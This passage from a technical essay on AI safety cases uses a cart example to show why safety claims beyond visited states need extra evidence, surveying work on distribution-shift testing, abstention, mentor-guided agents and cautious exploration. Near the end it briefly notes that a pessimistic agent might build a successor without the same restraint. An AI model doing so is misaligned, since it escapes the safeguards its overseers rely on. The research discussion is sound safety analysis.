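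The 3/n limit no longer holds when the policy or the environment changes. Part of it can still be used if the change to the policy affects only a few episodes. Suppose the old policy reached position 4 in 1% of episodes and always turned back, while the new one continues to position 5 from there but is otherwise identical. Its failure rate is at most the old rate plus 1 percentage point, which gives a limit of 1.03% after 10,000 episodes without a failure. An environmental change such as a worn wheel can affect every episode, so the count of episodes has to start again. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes research on AI alignment safety cases for paying too little attention to managing hazards throughout a system's life. A safety case that uses the 3/n limit should therefore specify the policy version, the operating conditions, and who will withdraw the claim when either changes.

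### Whether to rely on untested structure

An agent that assumes nothing about unvisited states can't learn safely on its own. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The agent has no way to tell which is which. Even when the agent can consult a mentor, the paper has to assume "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. It cites an earlier proof that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without this assumption. The paper argues that transferring knowledge between similar situations is fundamental to intelligence. For instance, a doctor can expect a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray to carry similar risks of cancer.

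The main argument against relying on such assumptions is that the agent gets no warning when one is false, as in Fiedler and colleagues' unsafe runs with a norm bound that was too low. Designers may also be tempted to choose the bound their conclusion needs. Passing several tests doesn't help much if they share a weakness. In its safety case, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists as a doubt that two claims rest on the same evaluation method. Similarly, a linearity test and a smoothness test that both use readings below position 4 are not independent evidence about position 10.

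Plaut and colleagues show that some structure is necessary, but their argument doesn't justify any particular bound. The cart's designers need an average slope below 1.37 over the 6 metres beyond position 4. The slope rose from 1.1 to 1.3 within the visited range, so they would have to explain why it should stop rising. Without that explanation, they shouldn't claim that position 10 is safe.

### Evidence from outside the record

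Several other kinds of evidence could support a claim about position 10, each with its own assumptions.

| Evidence | What it can add | What still has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Physical knowledge | A limit on how steep the cost curve can be | The law or measurement applies beyond position 4 |
| A simulator | Trial runs to position 10 without danger | The simulated track matches the real one there |
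| Unlabelled samples from the target region | A warning when the training data don't cover it | One rule determines the correct answer in both regions |
| A mentor's answers | A safe action in an unfamiliar state | The mentor is reliable and its advice carries over to similar states |
| Limited exploration | Cost readings from beyond position 4 | Each short step outward is safe |

Physical knowledge is most useful when it comes from measurements that don't involve the agent. If most of the cart's cost is the energy it uses on slopes, a surveyor could measure the gradient between positions 4 and 10 without sending the cart there. Simulators also need to be checked against independent measurements, because two simulators could both match the cart's own records and still disagree about position 10.

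Unlabelled samples are states from the target region without their costs, such as a list of the positions a new policy would visit. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study what a learner can do with them. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled examples from the target, and must either reject or accept and output a classifier. It has to meet two conditions with high probability:

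- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier's error rate on the target is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the target examples have the same distribution as the training examples, it accepts.

One method compares moments, which are averages of powers and products of the input variables. It rejects if the target's moments up to some degree k differ noticeably from those of the training distribution. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. This works because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that nearly agree on the training distribution therefore nearly agree on the target too. The method applies to classes that such polynomials approximate closely, including decision trees. Another method finds the classifiers that fit the training data and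 rejects if they disagree on too many target examples.

Both methods would reject if the cart's data came from positions 0 to 4 and the target were positions 4 to 10. The average position is 2 in the data and 7 in the target, so even the first moments differ. Suppose the designers assume that positions are safe up to some threshold and unsafe beyond it. Every threshold from 4 upward fits the data, but for any target position beyond 4, some of these thresholds make it safe and others make it unsafe. The methods can therefore keep the designers from making an unjustified claim, but they can't establish that position 10 is safe.

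The soundness condition also assumes that one classifier in the chosen class is correct in both regions. Klivans and colleagues prove that, if none is, no algorithm can guarantee a target error much smaller than λ, the smallest sum of training error and target error that any classifier in the class achieves. Suppose rain makes every position beyond 3 unsafe, but the cart still spends its time evenly between 0 and 4. Its positions have the same distribution as before, so completeness requires the learner to accept. But all the dry-weather labels were "safe", so a classifier that repeats them is wrong a quarter of the time in the rain, and λ is also one quarter.

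Some classes also take much longer to learn this way. For convex sets, Klivans and colleagues show that any algorithm meeting both conditions needs time exponential in the number of variables, while ordinary learning is considerably faster.

Related methods decide case by case whether to make a prediction. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) lets the learner abstain for a fixed penalty. Apart from a term that shrinks with more data, the learner's expected loss is at most that penalty multiplied by the statistical distance between the training and target distributions. This distance is 1 when the two don't overlap, so for positions beyond 4 the bound is no lower than the loss from always abstaining. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) guarantees a prediction only where all hypotheses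 that fit the data agree.

Both guarantees require the true function to be in the assumed class. A stronger assumption leaves fewer functions that fit, so the learner abstains less often, even if the assumption is false. With enough readings, all the straight lines that fit the cart's costs predict about 11.9 at position 10. A learner that considered only straight lines would therefore not abstain there, although the true cost is 15.

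A mentor can advise on a state without the agent having to try a dangerous action. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the agent normally follows a learned policy, but asks the mentor unless an earlier answer recommended the same action in a sufficiently similar state. Over time, the average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of steps on which the agent asks falls towards zero. The number of questions can still be large, growing roughly as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2) for n state variables and T steps. Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would take about 32,000 questions with one variable and 370,000 with six.

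Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, prove a guarantee for a pessimistic Bayesian agent with mentors. Actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a large negative reward that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. If the imagined loss is large enough, the agent's optimizing policy never causes a given kind of event before a mentor has caused it. The required loss doubles with each extra bit in the shortest program that recognizes the event.

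This guarantee assumes that the mentors never cause the harmful event, but it doesn't assume linear costs or a Lipschitz constant. It also blocks harmless events that no mentor has caused. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly as defined, and that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint.

Exploration in small steps needs a much weaker assumption than a direct move to position 10. Since the cost at position 4 is 4.8, the largest Lipschitz constant that guarantees a safe move depends on its length:

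| Next position | Largest constant that guarantees safety |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 16.4 |
| 5 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 1.37 |

An engineer who couldn't defend a limit of 1.37 per metre might easily defend 16.4. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) takes a similar approach for agents without a mentor, which can abstain from acting and learn only where they can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic. The cart would take new readings after each step and recalculate how far it could safely go. By position 8, the average slope since position 4 would be 1.6, which refutes the bound of 1.37. With the correct constant of 2 and accurate readings, the cart could approach position 9 without exceeding the cost limit, and its designers would learn that it must not continue to 10.
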